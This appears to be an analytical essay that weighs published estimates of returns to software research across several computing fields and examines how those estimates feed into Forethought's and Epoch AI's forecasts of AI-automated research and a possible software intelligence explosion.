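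Policymakers have generalised from such cases. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president reported that in many areas, gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson point out that the council's data came only from linear solvers.

Fields chosen for their fast progress do not necessarily have a high r, because fast progress also attracts researchers. Among the five fields with estimates, efficiency grew about eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming, yet their naive ratios are almost the same. SAT solving has the highest ratio, although its efficiency grew more slowly than that of computer vision, reinforcement learning or chess. Five fields are too few to establish a pattern, but choosing fast-moving fields probably biases estimates of r less than estimates of the speed of progress.

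### Fields with clean measures

An estimate of r also needs a measure of progress, and whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than what people want. Grace gives the example of speech recognition, where accuracy under set conditions is much easier to measure than the range of conditions in which a program works well enough to use. If developers work towards the measure, the estimated r will be higher than the r for usefulness.

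The SAT competitions allow a partial test, because developers can tune their solvers to the reused problems but not to the random ones, which are new every time. Grace reports more progress on the random problems and concludes that tuning had little effect, but the figures are less clear. Solving times for random problems fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile and 29% at the 75th, compared with 19% for the reused problems. Neither result covers fields without a benchmark, where the bias would show most.

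Bloom and colleagues used a different filter, keeping only cases where they could match an output with the research behind it. They looked into a large number of cases and reported the few in which they felt most confident. This requirement favours fields whose ideas come from one identifiable group of researchers. Language-model research would have trouble meeting it because of its many spillovers from other fields. The requirement does not directly favour fast progress, and they found research productivity falling everywhere they looked.

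### Records that did not survive

Researchers can measure a speed-up only on problems that appear in both the earlier and later tests. Of the 1,294 industrial and handcrafted problems in the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, 279 appeared in more than one. Grace could compare 189 of them. The organisers may also have kept problems they expected to stay suitably difficult, which would leave out those that became trivial and those that remained far too hard.

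Missing records can bias the result in either direction. A problem that no solver finishes in either of the years compared has no measurable speed-up, and leaving it out makes progress look faster. For example, Marques-Silva's lists include a circuit called c6288 that no solver finished within the time limit. A problem that goes from impossible to easy also drops out of an average speed-up, which makes progress look slower. This happened with most of the mixed-integer problems in the comparison of solvers from 2001 and 2020.

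Whole projects are also missing from the data. Stockfish has a complete public record partly because it succeeded and attracted volunteers for more than a decade. Developers of abandoned chess engines also did research, but no test server recorded it. If their efforts had grown faster than Stockfish's, counting them would lower the estimate of r for chess. A field that everyone abandoned would have no series to analyse.

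### The choice of period

The estimate can also depend heavily on which years an analyst chooses within a field. The next table divides each field's efficiency growth by a fixed rate of long-run growth in authors, 8% a year for SAT solving and 7% for linear programming.

| Field | Period | Efficiency growth per year | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, competition problems | 2007–2009 | 14% | 1.8 |
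| SAT solvers, competition problems | 2009–2011 | 45% | 5.6 |
| Linear programming, CPLEX | 1988–2004 | 51% | 7 |
| Linear programming, several solvers | 2001–2020 | 11% | 1.5 |

The SAT organisers changed computers in 2011, but Grace thinks the difference between the two periods is larger than the new hardware can explain. In chess, nearly all the progress of the top programs between 2006 and 2013 seemed to come in one jump, so a slightly different choice of years would have given a very different rate.

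In 2013, Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy in machine learning over the previous decades, though progress on some vision tasks had recently been faster. AI Impacts later added that these findings had not been updated and that the field had since sped up. The vision estimate of r starts in 2012, the year of AlexNet. That start date makes sense for studying deep learning, but it begins the record at a breakthrough and leaves out the slower years before it.

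### A sample from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson came closest to a sample that does not depend on how fast a field improved. They compared the courses at 20 leading computer science departments and picked 11 subjects that most of the departments taught, including databases, cryptography and robotics. They took one prominent textbook per subject for each decade since the 1960s, 57 in all, and listed the problems the textbooks treated as important. Each problem, with all the algorithms that solve it, forms one family. For example, the family for sorting a list by comparing its items has 18 algorithms.

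They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the number of steps in the worst case as problems grow large. For a problem of a given size, the yearly gain is

(steps of the first algorithm / steps of the latest one)^(1/years) − 1

One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first, from 1977, takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 there was one that takes about n. For a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain, which averages about 250-fold a year over the five years it took, or 87% a year over the 44 years to 2021. There has been no gain since 1982, because any algorithm must read the whole list to find the answer.

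For problems with a billion inputs, just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement. By Forethought's reading, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. The median family gained 28% a year. Fourteen percent of families gained more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose number of steps grows much more slowly.

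The sample probably favours algorithm families that improved, because textbook authors choose problems with interesting solutions. But the counting rules make some active fields look stagnant. Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods and gave no credit for switching from one exponential algorithm to another. The move from backtracking to clause learning in SAT solving would not count as progress, since both take exponential time in the worst case. The share of practical software fields without progress is therefore probably below half.

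### Adding the fields without progress

The five fields with estimates of r have a mean of 1.69 and a median of 1.44. Suppose an analyst adds fields where research effort grew but efficiency did not, so that r is zero:

| Fields without progress added to the five | Mean r | Median r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Adding four fields with an r of zero would bring the mean below one, and their share of the sample would then be close to the share in the textbook sample. This result depends heavily on SAT solving, the least secure of the five estimates. Without SAT, adding one field with an r of zero would bring the mean just below one.

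This calculation probably adds too many zeros, because r is zero only if more research produced no gain. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some stagnant families had already reached the best possible algorithm, others remained intractable and others received little attention. Where the best possible algorithm had already been found, r is zero. Where hardly anyone worked on the problem, neither efficiency nor research input grew, so we can't estimate r from the record.

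The example also adds only failures, but a broad sample contains extreme successes too. If research input grew by 7% a year in every family, the 14% with gains above 1,000% a year would each have a naive ratio above 34. The mean over all families would be at least 4.8 even if every other family had an r of zero. That mean is no more useful than the low one, because a gain from replacing an impractically slow algorithm is weak evidence of what the next doubling of research would bring.

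### The estimate of about four for algorithms in general

Forethought used the median instead. It divided the 28% yearly gain by the yearly growth in the number of people who might have produced it. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. Each grew around 7% a year, and 28/7 gives an r of about 4. Forethought calls the assumptions questionable and says to take the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

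As in chess, the result depends on the scale at which the analyst compares old and new algorithms:

| Inputs per problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median gain per year | Gain divided by 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 18% | 6% | 0.9 |
| A million | 30% | 15% | 2.1 |
| A billion | 43% | 28% | 4.0 |

Forethought chose a problem size of a billion because AI systems learn from very large datasets. But the calculation applies that size to the whole record, including decades when nobody could run such large problems, so early researchers get credit for savings that had no practical use at the time. An r of 4 therefore partly reflects the growth in problem sizes that faster computers made possible, and that growth would largely stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

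The median also depends heavily on which families are included. Since just under half of the families barely improved, the median family is among the slowest of those that did. If 50 of the 110 families with comparable gains are stagnant, adding a dozen more stagnant families would move the median into that group, and r would fall to about zero. Few families have an r near 4. Assuming the same 7% growth in input, nearly half would have an r close to zero and a quarter would have an r above about 10.

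The number of programmers is also a weak measure of research input, because most programmers do not invent algorithms and the count does not show how many people worked on each family. If the number of families grew along with the number of researchers, effort per family grew by less than 7% and r would be higher. If algorithm research grew faster than programming, r would be lower.

Growth was probably not steady either. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades while the number of computer scientists kept rising. Erdil and colleagues found that the naive ratio for Stockfish, whose early progress was also unusually fast, was almost three times the fitted value. The same correction would reduce the estimate of 4 to about 1.4, and the estimate for problems with a million inputs from 2.1 to about 0.7. The estimate of 4 is therefore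 weak evidence that r exceeds one for algorithms in general, and little support for any particular value.

### Whether fast fields are the right comparison

Training efficiency for language models doubles in less than a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Sorting algorithms that reached their limit decades ago are a poor guide to a field moving that fast, so it seems reasonable to leave the stagnant families out. Forethought gives most weight to language models because they are the most likely basis for AI systems that could automate AI research. It uses the broad survey partly as a guide to what might happen if a very different type of AI replaced them, and for that purpose the stagnant families should stay in.

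Restricting the comparison to fields where efficiency grew by more than 50% a year leaves computer vision, reinforcement learning and chess, whose estimates of r average 1.28. This restriction raises the average less than one might expect because it also removes SAT solving.

Fast fields also tend to slow down, an example of regression to the mean. Some fields have the highest measured returns because their returns are lastingly high, and others because of luck, measurement error or an unusually good period, which don't carry over to later years. Linear programming would have looked like an excellent field in 2004, just before its long standstill. Fields can also speed up, as machine learning did after 2013 and Go did after 2015.

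The SAT competitions show the same effect on a smaller scale. At the 25th percentile, types of random problem that took less than a second in one competition took 57% longer on average two years later, while those that took more than 100 seconds became about eight times faster. Part of this difference is real, because better solvers help more on hard problems. But a single solving time is a noisy measure of difficulty, so some problems were in the fast group by luck. The pattern disappears at the 75th percentile.

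A standard correction moves each measured value towards that of a typical field:

corrected r = (measured r)^w × (typical r)^(1 − w)

Here w is the share of the variation between measured values that reflects real differences rather than noise. Nobody has measured the typical r of a software field, so the next table shows the correction to the vision estimate of 1.44 for assumed typical values of 0.5 and 1.

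| Share of variation that is real (w) | Corrected r if a typical field has 0.5 | Corrected r if a typical field has 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 1.16 |

The two studies of ImageNet give a very rough idea of w. They covered the same field over overlapping years, but their naive ratios were 0.8 and 1.45. If that disagreement is typical, noise accounts for more than half of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) among the five published estimates, which puts w near 0.4. A sample that included stagnant fields would have more real variation, so w would be higher and the correction smaller. But the typical r would probably be lower too, which would lower the corrected value.

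## Why most estimates fall near or above one

The five published estimates of r are 0.83 for chess, 1.08 for linear programming, 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning and 3.54 for SAT solving. The first four lie within a factor of two of each other. Only the interval for SAT solving excludes one.

The five fields might share a single value of r. If each estimate follows a bell curve on a log scale with its published width, the best common value is 1.1, and chance would produce at least this much scatter about 7% of the time. Most of the scatter comes from SAT solving. Without it, the best common value is 1.0, and chance would produce at least as much scatter as remains about 40% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the estimates cluster, because intervals this wide are compatible with many different values.

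All five estimates are well above those for the whole US economy, where Epoch AI reports 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues and about 0.25 from its own fit. The economy's threshold for accelerating growth is also lower. In a simple growth model that Erdil and colleagues describe, extra output funds more capital, which is also used in research, and growth accelerates if r plus capital's share of output exceeds one. With a capital share of about a third, r must exceed two-thirds, so the US estimates still fall well short.

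### The pull of the prior

Erdil and colleagues used a prior with a median of one for four of the five estimates. If this prior explained the results, moving its median would move the estimates with it.

If the prior and posterior are both roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, the prior's weight in the update is the square of the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's width. The prior is so wide that this weight is small in every field. The next table uses the weight to estimate what the posterior medians would have been if the prior had the same width but a different centre.

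| Field | Weight on the prior | Median r, prior centred on 0.3 | Median r, prior centred on 1 (published) | Median r, prior centred on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2% | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8% | 1.43 | 1.58 | 1.73 |
| SAT solvers | 5% | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Linear programming | 12% | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.23 |

Only linear programming crosses one, and chess came out near one with no prior at all. The centre of the prior therefore explains little.

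Other parts of the prior matter more than its pull towards one. A 12% pull would lower the naive ratio for linear programming from 1.51 to 1.44, but the published median is 1.08. The rest of the drop probably comes from the assumed starting pace. Erdil and colleagues published their code, so anyone could check this by rerunning the update with other priors.

### Early rapid progress

In three of the four fields the medians stay close to the naive ratios, so they are only as reliable as the assumption of steady growth. In chess that assumption inflated the ratio almost threefold. If it does the same elsewhere, efficiency should have grown faster relative to research input early in each record than late.

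One extra measurement from the middle of the record is enough for a test. Let G1 be the efficiency gain up to the middle and G2 the gain up to the end, and let S1 and S2 be the sums of I^lambda over the same two spans. Erdil and colleagues derive

(G2^beta − 1) / (G1^beta − 1) = S2 / S1

Theta drops out, so for any assumed lambda the only unknown is beta. Take a field where the number of authors grows fourfold at a constant rate while efficiency grows eightfold, and let lambda be one. The right side is then three, and the naive ratio is 1.5 however the gain is spread over time. The value of r depends heavily on the spread:

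| Gain in the first half | Gain in the second half | r |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 0.7 |
| 2.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.5 |
| 2-fold | 4-fold | infinite (beta is zero) |

Where data exist for intermediate dates, they mostly show a slowdown. Allowing for this gave an r of about 0.7 for training ImageNet networks to AlexNet's accuracy and 0.5 to 0.9 for linear programming. The SAT records also slow down after 2008, though the tests may have caused that. The slowdown has the most direct evidence of all the explanations, and it could bring every estimate except the one for SAT solving to one or below.

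### Computing missing from the input

The four estimates other than chess count authors and leave out the computers that the authors use for experiments. Suppose that effective research input combines computing K and people L as

I = K^e × L^(1−e)

Here e is the percentage by which research input rises when computing rises by 1%. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

gI = e × gK + (1 − e) × gL

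In steady growth, r is gA/gI. An analyst who counts only people calculates gA/gL instead, and dividing one by the other shows the error:

people-only ratio = r × (e × gK + (1 − e) × gL) / gL

The factor multiplying r is greater than one whenever computing grows faster than the number of people. If people grow by 20% a year, computing grows by 60% and e is 0.5, the factor is (30 + 10)/20, or 2. If software efficiency also grows by 30% a year, the people-only ratio is 1.5, although r is 0.75.

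The size of the error in each field depends on figures that nobody has collected. If each researcher's computer budget stayed constant and computing per dollar doubled every two years, for example, total computing would grow 35 percentage points a year faster than the number of researchers.

| Field | Naive ratio, people only | Corrected, e = 0.1 | Corrected, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
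| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The correction is largest in fields where the number of authors grew slowly, and e is probably low in those fields. If research markets are competitive, e should equal computing's share of research spending. Someone who writes SAT solvers costs far more than the computer they use, so the correction for SAT solvers and linear programming is probably closer to the middle column. In the two fields where researchers train neural networks, e is probably higher and spending on computers also grew, so the table may understate the error.

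The figures for language models are rough. Ho and Whitfill put e, the weight on computing, at about 0.67, partly because OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. They estimate that from 2022 to 2025 OpenAI's computing grew at a continuous rate of 130% a year, its staff at 85%, and the training efficiency of language models at 110%. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.3. Counting both inputs lowers the ratio to 0.96, before any allowance for computing that stays fixed after automation.

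This bias may also explain part of the gap between the estimates for software and for the US economy. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research input as spending divided by researchers' wages, and that spending includes equipment.

The error can also have the opposite sign. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers the possibility that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown with the supply of computing, so researchers can't run many more experiments of that size than before. If only these experiments mattered, the effective gK would be close to zero, the factor would be below one, and counting people would make r look too low.

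The formula also assumes a moderate degree of substitution between computing and people. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tested this assumption on data from four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, computing and people were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became strong complements, so adding more of one achieved almost nothing without more of the other. They could not tell which model was right, because they had data from only four companies and rough measures of research computing and wages.

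### Software gains have tracked hardware gains

If computing is an important input to software research, software should improve faster where hardware does. Their overall rates of improvement are similar. In Grace's survey, software gained roughly 50–100% as much as hardware, and the economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, puts the two growth rates well within a factor of two of each other. The last three rows of the next table come from examples Hanson quotes.

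| Problem | Period | Hardware gain | Software gain | Software doublings per hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 9-fold | 0.7 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 50-fold | 1.3 |
| Stockfish, fast games | 2013–2021 | 8-fold | 32-fold | 1.7 |
| Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 11-fold (Moore's law) | 44-fold | 1.6 |
| A production-planning benchmark | 15 years | 1,000-fold | 43,000-fold | 1.5 |
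| Sparse systems of linear equations | 25 years | 10^4-fold | 10^6-fold | 1.5 |
| Simulating bodies that attract each other | 30 years | 10^7-fold | 10^10-fold | 1.4 |

The last column is also the naive ratio an analyst would get by treating faster machines as the only research input. The ratio would be lower if researchers had also bought more machines. People probably chose the last three examples because the software gains were large.

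Hanson finds it odd that algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates, because huge companies develop hardware through their own research, while many small teams develop algorithms and copy each other. He considers four explanations. Digital technologies may improve faster, but many of them don't. Better software tools may speed up both fields, though such tools play little part in accounts of either. New algorithms may make each generation of chips possible, but that isn't the explanation he has heard. He prefers the fourth, that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms and faster machines let researchers try more of them.

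Single processor cores have improved more slowly since the mid-2000s, while chips that do many calculations at once kept getting faster. If Hanson's explanation is right, progress should have slowed for algorithms that run step by step and kept its pace for parallel ones. Linear programming fits this prediction, since its main methods are hard to run in parallel and stood still from 2004 to about 2015. Neural networks, which suit graphics chips, also fit, since they improved rapidly from 2012. But SAT solvers use one core at a time and still made a clear jump in the late 2010s. The evidence for Hanson's explanation is suggestive at best. A much better test would be a field where the number of researchers kept growing while their computing power stood still.

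Hanson later added that faster hardware could also make known algorithms practical if they are only worthwhile on large problems. Davidson similarly suggests that, in AI, researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware. In that case extra computing adds to research input and also replenishes the supply of easy ideas, and this second effect makes beta look lower than it would be on fixed hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise predicts that estimates from a period of rapid growth in computing will be too high. Correcting the input with the formula above would not remove this bias.

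### Whether software research yields more

Software research may in fact have higher returns than other research. Developers can test an idea in hours and copy a good one at no cost, while a new drug needs years of trials. Several of the fields are also young.

Tests that need few resources make research faster, but that alone doesn't raise r, because in the Jones law they raise theta, not lambda or beta. Researchers reach the hard problems sooner and then slow down as much as they would have anyway. A young field's fast start doesn't mean a higher r either.

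Easy copying could raise lambda if researchers who see each other's results duplicate less work. Stockfish is a good case to check because its test log is public, but its lambda is only 0.39. Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong duplication in research generally, so nothing here suggests software is an exception.

The gap between software and the economy also depends on what counts as a doubling. US productivity, which covers everything the economy produces, grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, a rate that doubles it every 49 years. Training efficiency in vision may double in nine months, but only for one task. If doubling solver speed is a much smaller achievement than doubling national productivity, software will have a higher r even if its researchers are not fundamentally more productive.

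Older software fields still offer some evidence that software has higher returns. Researchers had worked on linear programming for half a century by 2001, yet its r, corrected for early growth, is two to three times the US value. To show that software is special, economists would need to estimate r for physical technologies with the same method and a comparable measure of efficiency. If r were still higher for software, the difference in returns would probably be real, though software's returns would not necessarily be above one.

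### How little an estimate near one settles

Tadepalli gives a recent example for language models. Efficiency grew 92% a year and research staff grew 86% a year, so the ratio of the two, r, is 1.07, just above the threshold of one. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52, and r is above one in 56% of the simulated draws.

With that much uncertainty, the central estimate would have to be about 2.1 to give a 95% chance that r exceeds one. If it stayed at 1.07, the error would have to shrink to about a tenth of its present size. That would take more than a hundred independent estimates of the same quality, and they would not remove a bias they all shared.

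This estimate, 1.07, is 7% above one, and the known biases are much larger than that. Counting computing as an input, with Ho and Whitfill's figures for its weight and growth, lowers the estimate to 0.80. The choice between two studies of ImageNet made nearly a twofold difference.

A value of r near one does give some information about the speed of progress. Suppose AI systems do all the research, lambda is 0.4 as in chess, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take about 5.8 years if r is 0.9 and 4.5 years if r is 1.1.

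## From the vision estimate to forecasts for language-model research

Forecasters of language-model research usually take a value of r from a narrow field, most often computer vision, and adjust it. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden start from the vision estimate of 1.4, make five adjustments and end at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The two values are close only because two of the adjustments nearly triple r and the other three then cut it by 70%.

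### Training, running and sample efficiency

The feedback argument depends on running efficiency, but the vision estimate measures training efficiency and the reinforcement learning estimate measures sample efficiency. The estimates for chess, SAT solving and linear programming do measure running efficiency, since they track how much computation a program needs to choose a move or solve a problem. But those programs have little in common with language models, which are large neural networks like the vision programs.

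In Forethought's March 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Davidson treat vision as the most relevant of the five fields. None offered both the right kind of program and the right kind of efficiency, so they gave priority to the kind of program. SAT and linear programming solvers don't usually rely on deep learning. Eth and Davidson say the chess engines in the data didn't either, although Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020. Reinforcement learning does use deep learning, but its estimate doesn't measure computation.

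Moving from training to running efficiency probably lowers r. Developers get the most from their training compute by increasing a model's size and its training data together. If a better design makes a model Z times smaller at the same ability, the model also needs about Z times less data, so training takes Z² times less compute but running takes only Z times less. A fourfold gain in training efficiency then gives a twofold gain in running efficiency, and r halves. But other improvements reduce training and running compute equally, and in vision the two kinds of efficiency doubled at nearly the same rate.

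In an appendix, Forethought's Davidson and Houlden estimate r for running efficiency alone, which lowers it from 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that make models more efficient to run after training, such as teaching a small model to imitate a large one or storing a model's numbers less precisely. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But they leave out the three reductions they apply in their main estimate. Applying just the two that concern computing power would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8.

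Their main estimate uses a broader measure, total cognitive output. Software has doubled when an improvement speeds up AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI system would. This is the right quantity for the feedback argument, but using it requires estimating how many more copies would match a given improvement in the model.

### The five adjustments

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
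|---|---|---|---|
| None (the vision estimate) | | 1.4 | Data: one average speed-up and a count of authors |
| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Partly data, from small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Gains after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Constant computing for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Fixed scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Data for the ratio, judgement for what it means |
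| Returns fall as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Judgement, using a measured trend |

When training efficiency doubles, a company can train a better model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this improvement is as useful as two doublings in the number of copies of the model. Small machine-learning experiments, which they give more weight, suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of how people's productivity rises with their ability suggest 2.5. Both figures include half a doubling because the better model also takes less compute to run than one that reached the same ability through more training compute alone.

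Davidson later checked this exchange rate in another way. Under the simulation's other assumptions, a factor of 2 implies that ten times more effective training computation makes research about four times as fast. Davidson then estimated the same speedup by combining a survey of researchers at AI companies with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how much computation separates an ordinary expert from a top one. Research came out only 2.2 times as fast, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.1 and, after the remaining steps, an r of about 0.7. Davidson conceded that the original estimate might put too much weight on capability. But the lower figure implies that a better model is worth less than twice as many copies of the old one, which Davidson thought was wrong.

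After pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, developers improve the model with further training, better prompts and programs that let it use tools. Davidson and Houlden think these methods could matter a great deal, especially if they let models think faster, but they expect strongly diminishing returns when the underlying model stays the same, so they use a factor of 1.45 as a compromise. Eth and Davidson had allowed for a factor of up to 2, partly because Anthropic informally estimated that such methods were worth a threefold increase in training computation each year, about as much as better training algorithms.

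This adjustment raises output without raising input. The vision estimate divides progress by the growth in the number of vision authors, but other researchers developed these methods. Their field is young and has probably grown very fast, so counting them would remove part of the increase in the estimate.

The vision estimate leaves out the growth in computing for experiments, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter, partly because they think the most important experiments are so large that their number hasn't grown, and partly because experiments on post-training methods need less computing.

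Their own simulation, which gives thinking and computing equal weight in research, suggests a larger cut. If computing for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, an estimate that counts only people would be twice r on fixed chips, so the right factor would be 0.5 and the final r about 0.8. A factor of 0.75 is correct only if useful computing grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. That is possible if only the largest experiments matter, but nobody has measured it.

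Davidson and Houlden use the two ImageNet studies to remove the easy improvements that researchers may have found at each new scale of hardware. They divide the nine-month doubling time by the 16-month one, because the slower figure holds accuracy fixed. They note that this may remove slightly too much, since the computation needed for a fixed accuracy falls over time, while a fixed stock of chips stays the same size.

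A larger problem is that much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from their methods, not from scale. But scale could also have a larger effect in language models than in vision. Tadepalli uses a growth rate for gains that do not depend on scale that is about a tenth of the rate for all training gains. Using that ratio in place of 9/16 would cut r from 3 to about 0.3.

Returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so Davidson and Houlden expect software to become more like other fields. They guess that software can make about ten more tenfold gains before it reaches its limits, and that r falls linearly to zero as it does, so each gain lowers r by 0.17. At roughly one tenfold gain every two years, they allow for three by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2.

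In an earlier version, Davidson had calculated the same 0.5 fall in r differently. That version allowed for six tenfold gains by 2030, which would lower r by 1.02. It then halved the fall to account for progress after pretraining, without explaining why. The full fall would have left r at 0.7.

The result also depends heavily on how much more efficient software can become. In one variant of the simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that 14 tenfold gains remain, which would leave r at about 1.3. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, assumes by default that software can become 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, or four tenfold gains. With that limit, r would fall to about 0.4 by 2030. The limit covers only deep learning in roughly its present form, and Epoch AI allows for anything from a 50-fold to a hundred-million-fold gain.

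Davidson and Houlden also chose the width of the final range, 0.4 to 3.6. They set its ends at a third of the median and three times the median and assumed a log-uniform distribution between them, which gives a 58% probability that r is above one. If each of the five adjustments is accurate to within a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty, including that of the vision estimate, is a factor of about 2.9 in either direction, close to the factor of three they chose. If each adjustment could be off by a factor of two, the range should extend about fivefold each way.

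### What an r of 1.2 implies

Davidson and Houlden use this r to simulate what happens after AI systems take over all the research at an AI company. They assume that each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, and software has recently been doubling every three months. Each doubling then takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

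times as long as the one before. Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of thinking doubles. Their median for p is 0.3, which is a lambda of 0.6 times the weight of 0.5 on thinking. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last.

Even that slight acceleration soon ends, because r falls as software nears its limits. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that 11 tenfold gains remain when AI systems take over the research. In that case, r drops below one after eight doublings, when progress is about 17% faster than at the start, and progress slows from there. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI systems replace the researchers. The two estimate that this jump makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

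With the other parameters at their medians, the simulation gives these results for the first year:

| Starting r | Software doublings | Years of software progress at the recent pace | Years of overall AI progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 1.7 | 37 | 9 | 5 |

The last column is half the one before because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing. A starting r below one still gives about two years of progress in one year. The initial jump matters at least as much as r. If the jump were twofold instead of eightfold, an r of 1.2 would give only about nine doublings in the first year.

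Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with values drawn from all their ranges. They put the probability of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. They treat these numbers as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also try a version in which AI systems gradually speed up research before taking it over. Because this version starts earlier, they skip the reduction for approaching limits and use a median r of 1.7. The probability of more than ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%.

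### Several forecasts from one survey

Eth and Davidson had given a range for r in March 2025, using fewer steps. They started from the vision estimate, allowed up to a factor of two for methods used after pretraining and plausibly another factor of two for capability, and reached a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2, centred on one, to allow for fixed hardware. They thought a software intelligence explosion was at least fairly likely if chips stayed fixed, but said nobody could be confident either way.

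Forethought checks the higher range against hardware. Each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware came with about seven doublings of computing per dollar over the long run, and about five for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures make an r of up to 4 for software look less extraordinary, but the comparison is weak. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the hardware figures include gains from mass production and workers' growing experience as well as from research, and that much of the spending paid for experiments rather than people.

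Epoch AI's derivation in *GATE* is much shorter. It takes returns of about 1.25 from the work of Erdil and colleagues, citing vision and chess as examples. That is close to 1.23, the average of their five estimates without SAT solving. It then divides a lambda of 0.4, taken from Stockfish, by 1.25 to get a beta of 0.32. Research input in *GATE* is money, and Epoch AI assumes that a 1% increase in spending buys only about 0.35% more research labour. The exponent on spending is therefore 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14, and doubling the research budget yields only 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, doublings of efficiency. This figure is lower than 1.25 because it measures returns to dollars instead of researchers.

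All three forecasts rest on the 2024 estimates by Erdil and colleagues, so their agreement on a value near or slightly above one does not independently confirm it. Epoch AI's range for beta, 0.1 to 1, implies an r between 0.4 and 4, almost the same as Davidson and Houlden's range, but both groups chose their ranges by judgement. Any error in the original estimates carries over into the forecasts. For instance, if the number of relevant vision researchers had grown by 30% a year rather than 64%, Davidson and Houlden's starting value would be 3.1 and their final r about 2.7.

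### Starting from language models instead

In an exchange with Davidson, Greenblatt preferred to start from language models and arrived at a higher initial r, because progress there looked faster. He also saw less need for some of the later reductions. He admitted judging the rate of progress by eye, from the quality of successive models and from a few open ones, whereas vision researchers can look up benchmark results and training costs. He thought the vision estimate might not apply to language models, but that an estimate from language models relies on incomplete data, since outsiders don't know how many people the companies employ or what their training runs cost.

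Greenblatt still thought that being closer to the real question might outweigh the poorer numbers. That is reasonable if estimates of the missing figures are off by less than the vision adjustments, but neither error is known. An estimate based on the training efficiency of language models would also need, at least in part, the adjustments for capability, for methods used after pretraining and for fixed computing.

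Greenblatt and Davidson also disagreed about how returns would fall near the limits. Greenblatt expected a steeper fall than a straight line would give, partly because of how returns diminished in chipmaking. Davidson replied that chipmaking is hard to use as a guide because nobody knows how far chips are from their own limits.

Other critics think the forecast looks more rigorous than its evidence justifies. One objected that a 40-page paper with growth equations and thousands of simulated outcomes would lead casual readers to overestimate what its authors know. The critic's main example was the distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning could make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient, and the critic saw no argument against 300 times or three million. Another objection was that much of the evidence for the initial speed-up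 came from five researchers' guesses.

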